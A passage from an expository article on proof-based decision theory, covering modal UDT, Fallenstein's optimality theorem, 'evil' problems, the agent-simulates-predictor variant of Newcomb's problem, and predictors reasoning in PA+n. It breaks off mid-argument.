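3. Mutual cooperation pays more, so both cooperate.
4. The supposition in step 1 therefore implies that A cooperates exactly when B does, and by Löb's theorem this is provable outright.

Slepnev located the error in step 3. As in Newcomb's problem, the players' choice follows from PA only if we also assume that PA is consistent, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Slepnev had earlier written a program that cooperates by such an argument, but it cooperates as soon as it finds a certain proof, without comparing payoffs. Nesov suggested that the program cooperate if it finds any two proofs that cooperation has a higher payoff than defection. Slepnev agreed that this would probably work, but objected that it still favours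 cooperation by design, because a proof that defection has a higher payoff would not make the program defect.

The later work on fixed points offers a way to handle the mildest case. Modal UDT uses only the ranking of outcomes, so two such players that search in the same order satisfy the same pair of equations even if one player's payoffs are ten times the other's. Swapping the players in a solution gives a solution again, and the solution is unique, so PA proves that the players make the same move, and they cooperate. When the players rank the outcomes differently, swapping them changes the equations, and the argument no longer applies.

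Slepnev doubted that a general solution exists. A payoff-maximising algorithm that worked in every game would pick out one correct outcome for every bargaining problem, including those in which the players cannot make side payments, but game theorists have proposed many solutions to such problems without agreeing on one. Dai drew a similar lesson from the two labelled copies. If reasoning about logical connections fails to coordinate even two copies with the same goal, it is unlikely to be enough for players with different programs and different goals. Slepnev listed the Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs as an open problem in 2010, and Dai wrote in 2023 that it was still open.

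| Problem | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, exact copy | Cooperates, receives 2 | Both moves are outputs of A |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, copy written differently | Cooperates if PA proves the programs equivalent | The proof links the two moves |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 80% copy | Cooperates, averages 1.6 | U contains the chance of a match |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pays, receives 999,000 | The driver's prediction is an output of A |
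| Counterfactual mugging | Pays, averages $4,950 | U averages over both sides of the coin |
| Two labelled copies | Choose differently, $10 each | A returns a whole policy |
| Bonus if PA is inconsistent | No verdict | PA proves no exact payoff |
| Games with unequal payoffs | No general verdict | The players are no longer copies |

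## When is modal UDT provably optimal?

The results so far each cover a single problem. In November 2014, Fallenstein used the facts collected in *A primer on provability logic* to prove that modal UDT gets the best available outcome in a class of problems, provided it reasons from strong enough axioms.

The class has to leave some problems out, because one can write a universe program that rewards any agent for anything. In an example by the LessWrong user drnickbone, Omega leaves the opaque box empty if it detects that the agent runs Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, and otherwise puts in $1 million. A commenter imagined an agent that writes a description of each option and picks the first alphabetically. Omega could make this agent the most successful by paying it $1,000 and torturing everyone else, but nobody would conclude that one should choose alphabetically.

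### Fair problems

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which presents a later theory related to updateless decision theory, informally calls a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense because the predictor responds to the agent's choice, not to the decision theory that produced it. The paper leaves open whether anyone can make the notion precise.

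For problems written in provability logic, Fallenstein had already proposed a precise version. Let a and b be two lists of variables for an agent's actions, and let P(a) and P(b) be the outcomes of a decision problem P for the two agents. The problem is *provably extensional* if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

where a ↔ b means that a₁ ↔ b₁, a₂ ↔ b₂ and so on. In words, GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome.

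If no variable for the agent's action appears inside a box, this formula is a tautology of propositional logic, so GL proves it. Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent is an example. The problem may still contain boxes around formulas that don't involve the agent.

The condition can fail when a variable appears inside a box. Suppose that a universe pays out exactly when PA proves that the agent takes action 1, so that P₁(a) ↔ □a₁. Let one agent's formula for action 1 be ⊤, and let another's be ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. Both formulas are true, so both agents take action 1. But PA proves only the first formula, so only the first agent gets paid. GL allows one formula to replace another inside a box only if it proves that the two are equivalent, and it doesn't prove that these two are, even though they have the same truth value.

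A provably extensional problem can be described by a table with one outcome for each action. Let cᵢ be the constant agent that always takes action i. Any agent that takes action i agrees with cᵢ, so it gets the same outcome, which we call f(i). The best outcome any agent can get is therefore the best entry in the table. However, PA may be unable to prove what the entries are, so an agent that relies on proofs can fail to get the best outcome.

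### Evil problems

No single theory gets the best entry in every such table. The argument comes from drnickbone, who looked for problems as fair as Newcomb's in which timeless decision theory does worse than causal decision theory. In one of them, Omega has already simulated an agent running timeless decision theory on this problem, and has put the million in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box. A real agent running the same theory knows its choice matches the simulation's, so it takes one box and receives $1,000,000. An agent running any other theory can work out that the simulated agent took one box, then take both and receive $1,001,000.

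Commenters disagreed about whether this is fair. One proposed a copy of the theory that differs in some irrelevant detail, so that Omega does not recognise it as a duplicate. The copy would take both boxes and get the extra $1,000, which suggests that Omega is covertly singling out one theory. The reply was that the payoff still depends only on which boxes the agent takes, so the definition of fairness does not exclude this, even if it is discrimination.

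Fallenstein turned the argument into a theorem about modal decision theories. Choose any such theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes, and call it the victim. The "evil" problem against T works out which action T takes in this same problem. An agent that takes the same action gets the second-best outcome, and an agent that takes a different action gets the best one. If the formulas B = (B₁, …, Bₘ) describe the victim's action, then

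- P₁(a) ↔ ¬(a ↔ B)
- P₂(a) ↔ (a ↔ B)

and every other outcome is impossible.

The problem depends on what T does, and T's action depends on the problem. The fixed point theorem ensures that both are still well defined, because T can refer to its universe only inside boxes. The victim always takes the same action as itself, so GL proves that the victim gets the second-best outcome. B is therefore the action T takes in a universe where the second-best outcome occurs regardless of the action taken.

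An evil problem is provably extensional because all its boxes are inside B, a list of closed formulas, and the variables for the actual agent are outside the boxes. T gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that always takes some other action gets the best. Such a problem exists for every modal decision theory T, including modal UDT, so each one does worse than a very simple agent on some provably extensional problem.

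It matters that the problem targets the same agent whoever is choosing. A commenter suggested an Omega that simulates whichever agent it faces and puts $100 in the box that the simulation does not take. Every deterministic agent then gets nothing, so no theory does worse than another.

### The optimality theorem

In an evil problem, one fact would be enough to win, namely which action the victim takes, but the victim cannot prove what follows from it. Fallenstein proved a positive result in which modal UDT has the missing facts as axioms. For every provably extensional problem, there is a true closed formula φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get if it searches for proofs in PA with φ added as an axiom. Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares had earlier found a version for agents with a limit on proof length.

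The box of GL refers to proofs in PA alone, but it can also express provability in PA with an added axiom φ, because PA + φ proves ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ. Modal UDT therefore keeps the same form, with each test □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) replaced by □(φ → (Aᵢ → Uⱼ)).

Fallenstein takes φ to be the true table, in which the constant agent c₁ gets outcome f(1), c₂ gets f(2), and so on for every action. Let j\* be the best outcome in the table, and let i\* be the first action in the agent's search order that leads to it. The proof has four steps.

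1. No agent can do better than j\*. Every agent takes some action i, and by extensionality it gets f(i).
2. The enlarged system proves Aᵢ\* → Uⱼ\*. Suppose that the agent takes i\*. It then agrees with the constant agent cᵢ\*, so by extensionality it gets the same outcome, and φ states that this outcome is j\*.
3. The agent's search therefore stops at the pair (j\*, i\*), unless it has already stopped at an earlier pair.
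4. It cannot have stopped earlier. If it had stopped at (j′, i′), it would have taken i′ after proving Aᵢ′ → Uⱼ′. The system is sound, because PA is sound and φ is true, so the agent would really get j′. If j′ is better than j\*, this contradicts step 1. If j′ equals j\*, then i′ is an earlier action that leads to j\*, which contradicts the choice of i\*.

So the agent takes i\* and gets j\*. Fallenstein also checked that the result holds for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

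An agent can know the table and still choose badly, so adding the table to its axioms does not by itself guarantee optimality. In the problem with the two bills, PA could prove both true payoffs, and some search orders still led to the $5. Step 4 shows that this cannot happen to modal UDT, which tries the best outcomes first.

φ is unnecessary in many problems. If a problem contains no boxes, putting a constant agent into it leaves a formula made only of ⊤, ⊥ and the ordinary connectives, which PA can prove or disprove. Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy and Parfit's hitchhiker contain no boxes, so modal UDT is optimal in them with PA alone.

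### Comparing modal UDT with one rival

Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version, which Fallenstein proved. Let T be any modal decision theory and φ any true closed formula. If PA + φ proves which action T takes in a provably extensional problem and which outcome T gets, then modal UDT using PA + φ gets an outcome at least as good.

The proof follows the one above. Suppose the system proves that the rival takes action i and gets outcome j. By extensionality, it proves that any agent taking action i gets j, so it proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ for the modal UDT agent. The search therefore stops at the pair (i, j) or an earlier one. All earlier pairs have outcomes at least as good as j, and soundness ensures that the agent gets the outcome in the pair where the search stops.

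The original theorem is the special case in which the rival is a constant agent that always takes the best action. Christiano's version also gives a guarantee when only part of the table is provable. If the system can prove that one cautious action yields 5, then modal UDT gets at least 5, however little the system can prove about the alternatives.

The proof system has to prove the rival's outcome as well as its action. On the evil problem against modal UDT over PA, PA can easily prove that the agent which always takes action 2 does so, but it cannot prove that this agent gets the best outcome. If PA could prove this, modal UDT would get the best outcome too, and the problem is designed so that it doesn't.

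### Consistency axioms are enough

If φ is the true table, every problem needs its own axiom. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that consistency statements can replace all these tables.

Barasz and colleagues had already used these systems in their work on games between programs. PA+1 is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. The axiom of PA+1 is written ¬□⊥. PA+1 is inconsistent exactly if PA proves □⊥, so the statement that PA+1 is consistent is ¬□□⊥. In general, PA+n is PA with the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row. These axioms are all true because PA is sound, but by Gödel's second theorem none of the systems can prove the axiom of the next.

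Each table entry is a closed formula, and PA+n can decide any closed formula of GL once n is large enough. This is because every such formula has a normal form that combines the blocks ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. *On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL* (2013) notes that each block implies the longer ones, so the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ refutes □ⁿ⊥ and every shorter block. If the normal form contains no block longer than □ⁿ⊥, PA+n can replace every block with ⊥ and work out the truth value.

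It is enough for n to equal the maximum depth of nested boxes in the formula. For example, if no formula in the table has boxes nested more than two deep, PA+2 can prove the whole table, and modal UDT over PA+2 is optimal. Larger values of n also work, because the stronger systems still prove the table and are sound. When Fallenstein and Herreshoff made this observation, they knew the decidability result only as an unpublished folk theorem, but it turned out to be in Boolos's textbook.

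The simplification holds only for problems written in the language of GL. Barasz and colleagues mention an arithmetical statement that no PA+n can decide: the consistency of PA+ω, the theory that combines the axioms of every PA+n. If a universe rewarded action 1 exactly when this statement was true, no choice of n would let the agent prove the table. The four-step proof would still work if the true table itself were added as an axiom of arithmetic.

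### A bet on the consistency of PA

The universe in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* makes the need for stronger axioms easy to see:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    return 5
```

PA is consistent, so action 1 pays 10 and action 2 pays 5. PA can prove the second payoff but not the first.

We can work out what modal UDT does by evaluating it level by level. In PA+n, the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ is false at levels 0 to n − 1 and true from level n on. A test in PA+n therefore succeeds at a given level if the implication holds at every lower level from n up. For each outcome, the agents below test action 1 before action 2. The outcomes, from best to worst, are 10, 5 and 0.

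| Level | Is PA consistent? | Modal UDT over PA | Modal UDT over PA+1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | action 1, receives 0 | action 1, receives 0 |
| 1 | yes | action 2, receives 5 | action 1, receives 10 |
| 2 and above | yes | action 2, receives 5 | action 1, receives 10 |

With PA alone, the agent first tests whether PA proves that action 1 pays 10. At level 0 the agent takes action 1 and receives 0, so this test fails from level 1 on. At level 1 the agent takes action 2 because of a spurious implication that it pays 10. From level 2 on, no test for a payoff of 10 succeeds. The agent also cannot prove that action 1 pays 5, but it can prove that action 2 does, so it takes action 2. The real payoff is 5, exactly the minimum that Christiano's version guarantees, since PA proves that the agent that always takes action 2 receives 5.

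PA+1 excludes level 0. Action 1 yields 10 at every other level, so the first test succeeds and the agent receives 10. This agrees with the general rule, because the table contains □⊥ and no more deeply nested boxes.

The theorem is about what the axioms guarantee, but PA alone can also succeed here if the search order happens to make up for the missing axiom. If the agent tests action 2 before action 1, it takes action 2 at level 0. PA can then prove that the agent takes action 1 only if PA is consistent, and therefore that action 1 yields 10. The agent finds this proof and takes action 1.

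### The evil problem against modal UDT

Suppose the victim is modal UDT over PA, with two actions and two outcomes, and it tests action 1 first. It gets the worse outcome whatever it does, so the better one is impossible for it, just as getting $1,001,000 is impossible in Newcomb's problem.

Its tests therefore give the same results as in that problem. It takes action 1 at level 0, action 2 at level 1, and action 1 from level 2 on. In reality it takes action 1, so any agent that takes action 2 gets the best outcome.

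Modal UDT over PA+1, again with action 1 tested first, finds the winning action:

| Level | Victim's action | Action of modal UDT over PA+1 | Its outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | second-best |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | best |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | second-best |
| 3 and above | 1 | 2 | best |

At levels 0 and 1, PA+1 has no lower levels to check, so the first test succeeds and the agent takes action 1. At level 2, PA+1 checks only level 1, where action 1 led to the best outcome, so the agent takes action 1 again. But the victim has switched back to action 1, so the two match and the agent misses the best outcome. At level 3, the first test fails because of level 2, and the second succeeds because the agent did not take action 2 at level 1 or level 2. The agent therefore takes action 2, differs from the victim and gets the best outcome. From then on, the implication "action 2 leads to the best outcome"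 holds because the agent keeps acting on it and getting the best outcome.

PA+1 is weaker than the theorem requires. As in Newcomb's problem, the formula saying that the victim takes action 1 is equivalent to □□⊥ → □⊥. PA+1 cannot prove this formula, because it is false at level 1. Proving the whole table requires PA+2. The success of PA+1 depends on the search order. If this agent tests action 2 first and the victim is unchanged, the calculation gives action 1 and the second-best outcome. With PA+2, the agent gets the best outcome in either order.

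### No version wins everywhere

Modal UDT over PA+1 is itself a modal decision theory, so there is an evil problem against it, and likewise for PA+2 and every later system. The same calculation, with action 1 always tested first, gives the following outcomes:

| Agent | Problem against PA | Problem against PA+1 | Problem against PA+2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT over PA | second-best | second-best | second-best |
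| Modal UDT over PA+1 | best | second-best | second-best |
| Modal UDT over PA+2 | best | best | second-best |

The true table is the same in all three problems. Each victim takes action 1, so action 2 leads to the best outcome. The problems differ only in how strong a system has to be to prove this. Although extensionality guarantees that the payoff depends only on the action, the agent may be unable to discover how.

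Every provably extensional problem has an n that works, but no single n works for all of them. For any finite list of these problems, modal UDT is optimal on the whole list if n is the largest value that any of them requires. Someone who knows roughly which problems the agent will face can choose a large n to be safe, but the agent has no general way to tell, while facing a problem, that its n is too small.

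Letting the agent strengthen its axioms as it searches does not avoid the problem. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes an "escalating" version that moves to the next PA+n each time a search fails. Later searches can then prove that earlier ones found nothing, because they can rely on the consistency of the earlier systems. But the agent looks for the best outcomes first, so it uses its weakest axioms for the most valuable proofs. If its first search uses PA, it still receives only 5 in the bet on consistency. It also runs a fixed list of searches, so it is a modal decision theory and has an evil problem of its own.

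Christiano did not think evil problems count against the idea of an optimal decision theory. In drnickbone's version, a causal agent has to work out what the updateless agent does before it can choose, so it has to think strictly longer, and it is no surprise that it does better. On this view, an evil problem is just a computational question chosen to be slightly too hard for the agent it targets. Christiano proposed a weaker standard, under which an updateless agent should do at least as well as any rival once it learns what the rival decides.

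Christiano then noticed that a variant of Newcomb's problem breaks this standard too. Suppose Omega simulates an updateless agent told that the causal agent takes both boxes, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only one. A real updateless agent with the same information still does best by taking one box, because its choice matches the simulation's. It receives $1,000,000, and the causal agent receives $1,001,000. Knowing the rival's action does not help the updateless agent, because copying it would not earn the rival's payoff. This does not contradict Christiano's suggested version of the theorem, which requires a proof of what the rival gets.

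Christiano thought the difficulty might disappear if the agent could choose at random in a way the universe could not observe, but drnickbone had already described a problem for such agents. Omega sets out ten numbered boxes, simulates the agent several times, and puts $1,000,000 in the box the agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest number if there is a tie. The agent takes that box with probability at most 10%. Its best strategy is to take each box with equal probability, which puts the money in box 1. A different agent can work this out and win every time by taking box 1. Adding more boxes can make the simulated agent's chance of winning arbitrarily small.

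These results leave open what fairness should mean. *Functional Decision Theory* reports no success in constructing an intuitively fair dilemma in which its theory loses to a rival. Evil problems meet the paper's informal definition of fairness, read literally, so the claim holds only if "intuitively fair" excludes problems designed against a particular agent. Provable extensionality does not exclude them, and it is hard to see how a condition on payoffs alone could, since an evil problem may have the same true table as a harmless one.

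*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) states that proof-based UDT can identify the best policy only if there is a proof that the policy leads to a good outcome. Evil problems are artificially constructed so that no such proof exists. Whether this matters in practice depends on which problems an agent will meet, and a commenter on drnickbone's post thought it better to ask about that than about where to draw the line between fair and unfair problems. Since people may learn more about the problems agents will meet, the commenter argued against fixing a formal decision theory in advance, and in favour of making sure that people and their agents can keep reasoning about decision theory as philosophers do now.

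## What happens when the predictor also reasons by proof?

The predictors so far find out what the agent will do by running it or an equivalent program. The optimality theorem relies on this, because the payoff then depends only on the action. But a predictor could instead read the agent's source code and try to prove what it will do, just as the agent tries to prove what the predictor will do. Barasz and colleagues study this kind of mutual prediction between players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Proof-based agents already have trouble with it in Newcomb's problem, which needs only one agent and one predictor.

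### Agent simulates predictor

In April 2010 the AI researcher Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which more computing power leaves the agent poorer. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent runs updateless decision theory and is powerful enough to simulate the predictor completely.

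The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full. The content of the box is then fixed, whichever action the agent considers. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent receives $1,000. An agent that the predictor could expect to take one box would have received $1,000,000.

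Drescher distilled the problem, which became known as "agent simulates predictor", from Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios that Dai and others had discussed. A bargaining game that Slepnev described in 2011 has the same structure. A human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. Knowing this, the human writes 9. The agent foresees the 9, and its best reply is 1. The human gets the larger share because the agent can predict them, since writing 9 would be risky against an opponent that could not foresee it.

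Slepnev also turned Drescher's problem into a formal model. The agent goes through all proofs up to length M and takes the action with the highest proved payoff. The predictor goes through all proofs up to a much smaller length N and fills or empties the opaque box according to what it can prove about the agent. The predictor's formal system has one extra axiom, which states that the agent's system is consistent. With it, the predictor can reason as follows:

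1. The agent's search is long enough to include a record of the predictor's whole run. The agent will therefore prove that the opaque box contains X dollars, for some particular X.
2. It will then prove that taking one box pays X and that taking both pays X + 1,000.
3. It would take one box only if it also proved that doing so pays at least X + 1,000. It would then have proved two different payoffs for an action it takes, which is impossible if its system is consistent.
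4. So the agent will take both boxes.

The predictor never has to work out X, so the argument fits within N even though the agent's search is far longer. The predictor finds the argument and leaves the box empty.

### Stronger axioms against a longer search

In 2015 LaVictoire worked out a pair of cases that separate two kinds of power, the strength of a system's axioms and the length of the search. In both cases the universe program is

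```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

Of the agent and the predictor, one reasons in PA and searches through proofs of any length, while the other reasons in ZFC, a stronger system that proves PA is sound, but only considers proofs up to length N. The predictor outputs 1 if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box, and 2 if it finds a proof that the agent takes both or finds no proof. The agent tries the best payoffs first, like modal UDT, and takes both boxes if it finds no proof.

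Both cases use the same lemma. Let P be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a short proof that P halts within some stated number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of

P() = 1 ↔ PA proves "P() = 1".

The right-to-left direction holds because ZFC proves that PA is sound. The left-to-right direction holds because P halts, so PA can prove its output by writing out the run step by step. That PA proof may be enormous. A commenter pointed out that describing the memory of a program that has run for n steps can take about n symbols, so the obvious proof for the whole run takes about n². But ZFC only has to prove that the PA proof exists, which requires stating the limit on the running time (about log N symbols for a limit of N steps) but not carrying out the run.

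First give ZFC and the limited search to the agent, and PA and the unlimited search to the predictor. LaVictoire called this "agent trusts predictor". If N is large enough, the agent takes one box and finds it full:

1. The agent's search is limited, so the lemma applies to A. ZFC proves, within length N, that A() = 1 exactly when PA proves A() = 1. It follows that the opaque box is full exactly when the agent takes only that box.
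2. ZFC therefore proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000.
3. The agent finds no proof that either action pays $1,001,000, or that taking both boxes pays $1,000,000. If it did, it would take that action, and the predictor would foresee this and the payoff would be different. ZFC would then have proved something false about two programs that halt, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent.
4. The agent therefore takes one box. PA can prove this from the record of the agent's run, so the predictor finds a proof and fills the box.

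Now swap the two sides. The agent searches PA without limit, using a halting oracle, and the predictor searches ZFC up to length N. This is a formal version of Drescher's problem, and the agent ends up with $1,000:

1. The predictor's search is limited, so PA can trace its run and prove whether the opaque box is full.
2. Suppose the box is full. PA then proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. The agent takes both.
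3. Suppose the box is empty. PA then proves that taking both boxes pays $1,000. It proves no higher payoff for either action, and no payoff of $1,000 for taking one box, because the agent would act on such a proof and make it false. The agent again takes both.
4. ZFC can carry out all of this reasoning briefly, because it proves that PA is sound. The predictor therefore finds a proof that the agent takes both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty.

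| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | ZFC, proofs up to length N | PA, proofs of any length |
| Predictor | PA, proofs of any length | ZFC, proofs up to length N |
| Agent takes | one box | both boxes |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The agent that fails computes the prediction before it chooses, which the agent that succeeds cannot do. The successful agent knows only that the prediction will be right, so different actions go with different predictions.

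These results do not depend on limiting the length of proofs. Jessica Taylor, another researcher at MIRI, proposed a version in which both sides search without limit, and LaVictoire wrote it up. This version uses statements of the form "every natural number has property F", where a program can check F for any given number. Logicians call these Π₁ statements. "PA is consistent" is one of them, since it means that no number codes a PA proof of a contradiction. PA+Π₁ is PA with every true Π₁ statement added as an axiom. No program can list these axioms, so searching for proofs in PA+Π₁ requires a second-level oracle, which can answer halting questions about programs that use a halting oracle.

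Here PA+Π₁ replaces PA, and ZFC with an ordinary halting oracle replaces ZFC with a limited search. The behavior of a program with an ordinary oracle depends on which proofs exist. If there is no proof of φ, then "There is no proof of φ" is a true Π₁ statement and so an axiom of PA+Π₁. If there is a proof, PA can verify it. PA+Π₁ can therefore settle what the program does, and ZFC can prove that PA+Π₁ is sound. The lemma and both results still hold. The agent takes one box if it has ZFC and the predictor has the second-level oracle, and takes both boxes if the agent has the second-level oracle and the predictor has ZFC.

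### Is taking both boxes a mistake?

PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent that takes both boxes has no proof that the predictor is reliable. A commenter on LaVictoire's cases thought one could argue that taking both boxes is then correct, but was still worried by what PA does prove. PA proves that taking one box would pay $0, but not that it would pay $1,000,000. It should prove neither if the agent didn't know what the predictor would do, and it would prove both if taking one box led to a contradiction. Instead it proves only the $0 implication, which holds the prediction fixed, as a causal decision theorist would.

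A reader of Slepnev's post objected that the predictor has an unfair advantage because only the predictor has an axiom stating that the other side is consistent. Giving the agent a matching axiom would make both sides inconsistent. Suppose system S proves that system T is consistent, and T proves that S is consistent. If S were inconsistent, T could prove that S is inconsistent, which would make T inconsistent too. S can prove this implication, and since it also proves that T is consistent, it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, S is then inconsistent, and the same argument applies to T. If neither side has such an axiom, the predictor can no longer prove what the agent will do.

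*Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* raises a different doubt, that the problem may be unfair because the agent's algorithm matters as well as its decision. The predictor can predict only algorithms that are simple enough for it, which is not the case in the usual Newcomb's problem. One reply is to imagine a long series of such problems in which the predictor learns from the agent's earlier actions. Over time, only the agent's policy would matter, whatever its source code. Another reply is that a problem should be judged by whether it captures something about real situations, as the bargaining game above does. People do bargain with others whose reasoning they understand only in outline, so doing badly only against predictors of this kind still seems a serious weakness in a decision theory.

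If the problem is fair, an agent should be able to do better by ignoring some of what it can compute. A reader suggested to Slepnev that the agent might prove that relying on any proof longer than N leads to only $1,000, and then base its choice on a shorter proof. Slepnev agreed that this would work, and that the agent could even find the long proof if it then ignored it. But the existing agents had no way to respond to a proof about their own use of proofs.

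Nesov proposed extending the chicken rule to the predictor, so that the agent also acts against any early proof about the prediction. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent takes one box. Before choosing, the agent searches for M steps for a proof that the predictor will fill the box, and takes both boxes if it finds one. If both proof systems are sound, the agent finds no such proof within M steps, because otherwise the predictor would have falsely proved that the agent takes one box. The agent may still prove that the predictor will fill the box if the agent takes one box, and it needs only this conditional to choose well.

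Dai objected that a search through all proofs up to some length would have to find the record of the predictor's run, whatever the agent did in those M steps. Nesov replied that the agent would decide early, based on the conditional proof, and never simulate the predictor. M would be tiny compared with what the agent could compute. Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world were opponents that it should avoid predicting. Nesov thought it might avoid predicting facts of all kinds, provided it could still predict them conditionally on its own action. Nobody had shown that this was possible, and Nesov left open the problem of proving that such an agent and predictor would both settle on one box.

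### Two worlds that no theory wins

The difficulty is not peculiar to updateless agents. LaVictoire and Herreshoff found two very simple worlds such that every modal decision theory fails in at least one of them. Let a mean that the agent takes a certain action, and let g mean that the outcome is good. The first world rewards the agent for provably taking the action, and the second for provably not taking it:

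- World 1: g ↔ □a
- World 2: g ↔ □¬a

Each world is easy to win on its own. An agent that always takes the action wins in World 1, since PA can prove that it does so, and an agent that never takes the action wins in World 2.

To win in both worlds, a theory would have to respond differently to each, and PA would have to prove both responses. PA proves a closed formula only if it is true at every level, so at level 0 the theory would have to take the action in World 1 but not in World 2. But a modal decision theory refers to its world only inside boxes, and at level 0 every box is true, whatever is inside it. The theory therefore does the same thing in both worlds at level 0, and PA fails to prove one of the two responses.

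LaVictoire's proof reaches the same conclusion without using levels. If PA is inconsistent, all the decision theory's searches succeed and it does the same thing in both worlds. So if it acts differently in the two worlds, PA is consistent. If PA proved that the decision theory takes the winning action in each world, PA would therefore prove its own consistency, which it cannot do by Gödel's second theorem. The argument applies to the most careful design as well as the crudest, because it assumes only that the decision theory learns about the world through proofs.

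The level calculation indicates that a stronger predictor would not remove this limit for modal decision theories, although a comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests that it would. In the comment's setup, there are N actions and, for each one, a world that pays when PA+M proves that the agent takes that action. According to the comment, some theory should win in all N worlds once M is at least N − 1. A proof in PA+M only has to hold from level M on, so the theory can take any action at lower levels. But the predictor's box is true at every level up to M, whatever the agent does, so the worlds all give the same outcome at those levels. The theory therefore takes the same action in all of them at level M, where it would need to take different ones.

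### Newcomb's problem with PA on both sides

In LaVictoire's cases, each side is stronger than the other in one respect. Suppose instead that the agent is modal UDT over PA and the predictor also searches PA without limit, filling the opaque box exactly when PA proves that the agent takes one box. As before, A₁ means taking one box and A₂ taking both. The four outcomes, from best to worst, are:

- U₁, $1,001,000: U₁ ↔ A₂ ∧ □A₁
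- U₂, $1,000,000: U₂ ↔ A₁ ∧ □A₁
- U₃, $1,000: U₃ ↔ A₂ ∧ ¬□A₁
- U₄, nothing: U₄ ↔ A₁ ∧ ¬□A₁

For each outcome, the agent tests taking one box before it tests taking both. The opaque box is full at a given level if the agent takes one box at every lower level.

| Level | Opaque box | First test to succeed | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full | □(A₁ → U₁) | one box | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | full | □(A₂ → U₁) | both boxes | $1,001,000 |
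| 2 | empty | □(A₂ → U₁) | both boxes | $1,000 |
| 3 | empty | □(A₁ → U₂) | one box | $0 |
| 4 and above | empty | none | default | $0 or $1,000 |

At level 1, the agent has not taken both boxes at any lower level, so the implication A₂ → U₁ holds vacuously and the agent takes both boxes. The opaque box is full because the agent took one box at level 0, so the agent receives $1,001,000. At level 2 the same test succeeds again, but the opaque box is empty because the agent took both boxes at level 1.

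By level 4, each action has led to two different payoffs. Taking one box paid $1,000,000 at level 0 and nothing at level 3, while taking both paid $1,001,000 at level 1 and $1,000 at level 2. No test can succeed from then on, so in reality the agent proves nothing about the payoff of either action and takes its default action. It earns $1,000 if the default is to take both boxes. If the default is to take one box, the agent earns nothing, because PA cannot prove that the agent takes one box when this is false at levels 1 and 2.

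Changing the search order makes the outcome slightly worse. If the agent first tests taking both boxes, it takes both at levels 0 and 1 and only one from level 2 on. The opaque box is empty from level 1 on, so taking one box pays $0 at every level where the agent does so. PA can therefore prove A₁ → U₄, but it cannot prove any payoff for taking both boxes. The agent acts on this proof and receives nothing, whatever its default.

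Stronger axioms don't help here, although they eventually solve every problem that the optimality theorem covers. If the agent uses PA+1 and tests one box first, it takes one box at levels 0 and 1, then goes through the same steps as before, one level later. From level 5 on, it takes its default action. With PA+n, this happens from level n + 4 on. Giving the predictor PA+m doesn't help either, even if the agent also gets stronger axioms.

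An agent that always takes one box receives $1,000,000 in this problem, and PA can prove it. Christiano's version of the optimality theorem doesn't guarantee that modal UDT does at least as well, because the theorem requires the payoff to depend only on the action. Here the payoff also depends on whether PA can prove which action the agent takes. PA can easily prove this for an agent that ignores its surroundings, but not for one that runs a series of proof searches. Predicting modal UDT usually requires knowing that some of its searches fail, and PA cannot prove that any such search fails.

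### Predictors with stronger axioms

The consistency axioms of PA+n let a system prove that some searches in PA fail, so it seems plausible that a predictor using, say, PA+100 could work out what an agent with only a few PA searches will do. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* tests this idea on escalating modal UDT, which searches for proofs in PA first and moves on to PA+1, PA+2 and so on after each failed search.

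Both parts of a conjecture by LaVictoire are false. The conjecture covered problems where the payoff is a simple function of the agent's action and of what the predictor proves about it, and where the predictor's system is stronger than any the agent uses. The first part was that the predictor would be right about the agent, and the second was that the agent would choose the action that is best given a correct prediction.

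For the first part, take this world:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if PA+100 proves "A() == 2" else 0
    return 5
```

The agent first looks for a proof that action 1 pays 10. If it found one, it would take action 1 and receive 10, so PA+100 would have proved, falsely, that it takes action 2. PA+100 is sound, so this search fails. The agent also cannot prove that action 2 pays 10 or that action 1 pays 5. It can prove that action 2 pays 5, so it takes action 2. The remaining question is whether PA+100 can prove that the agent takes action 2.

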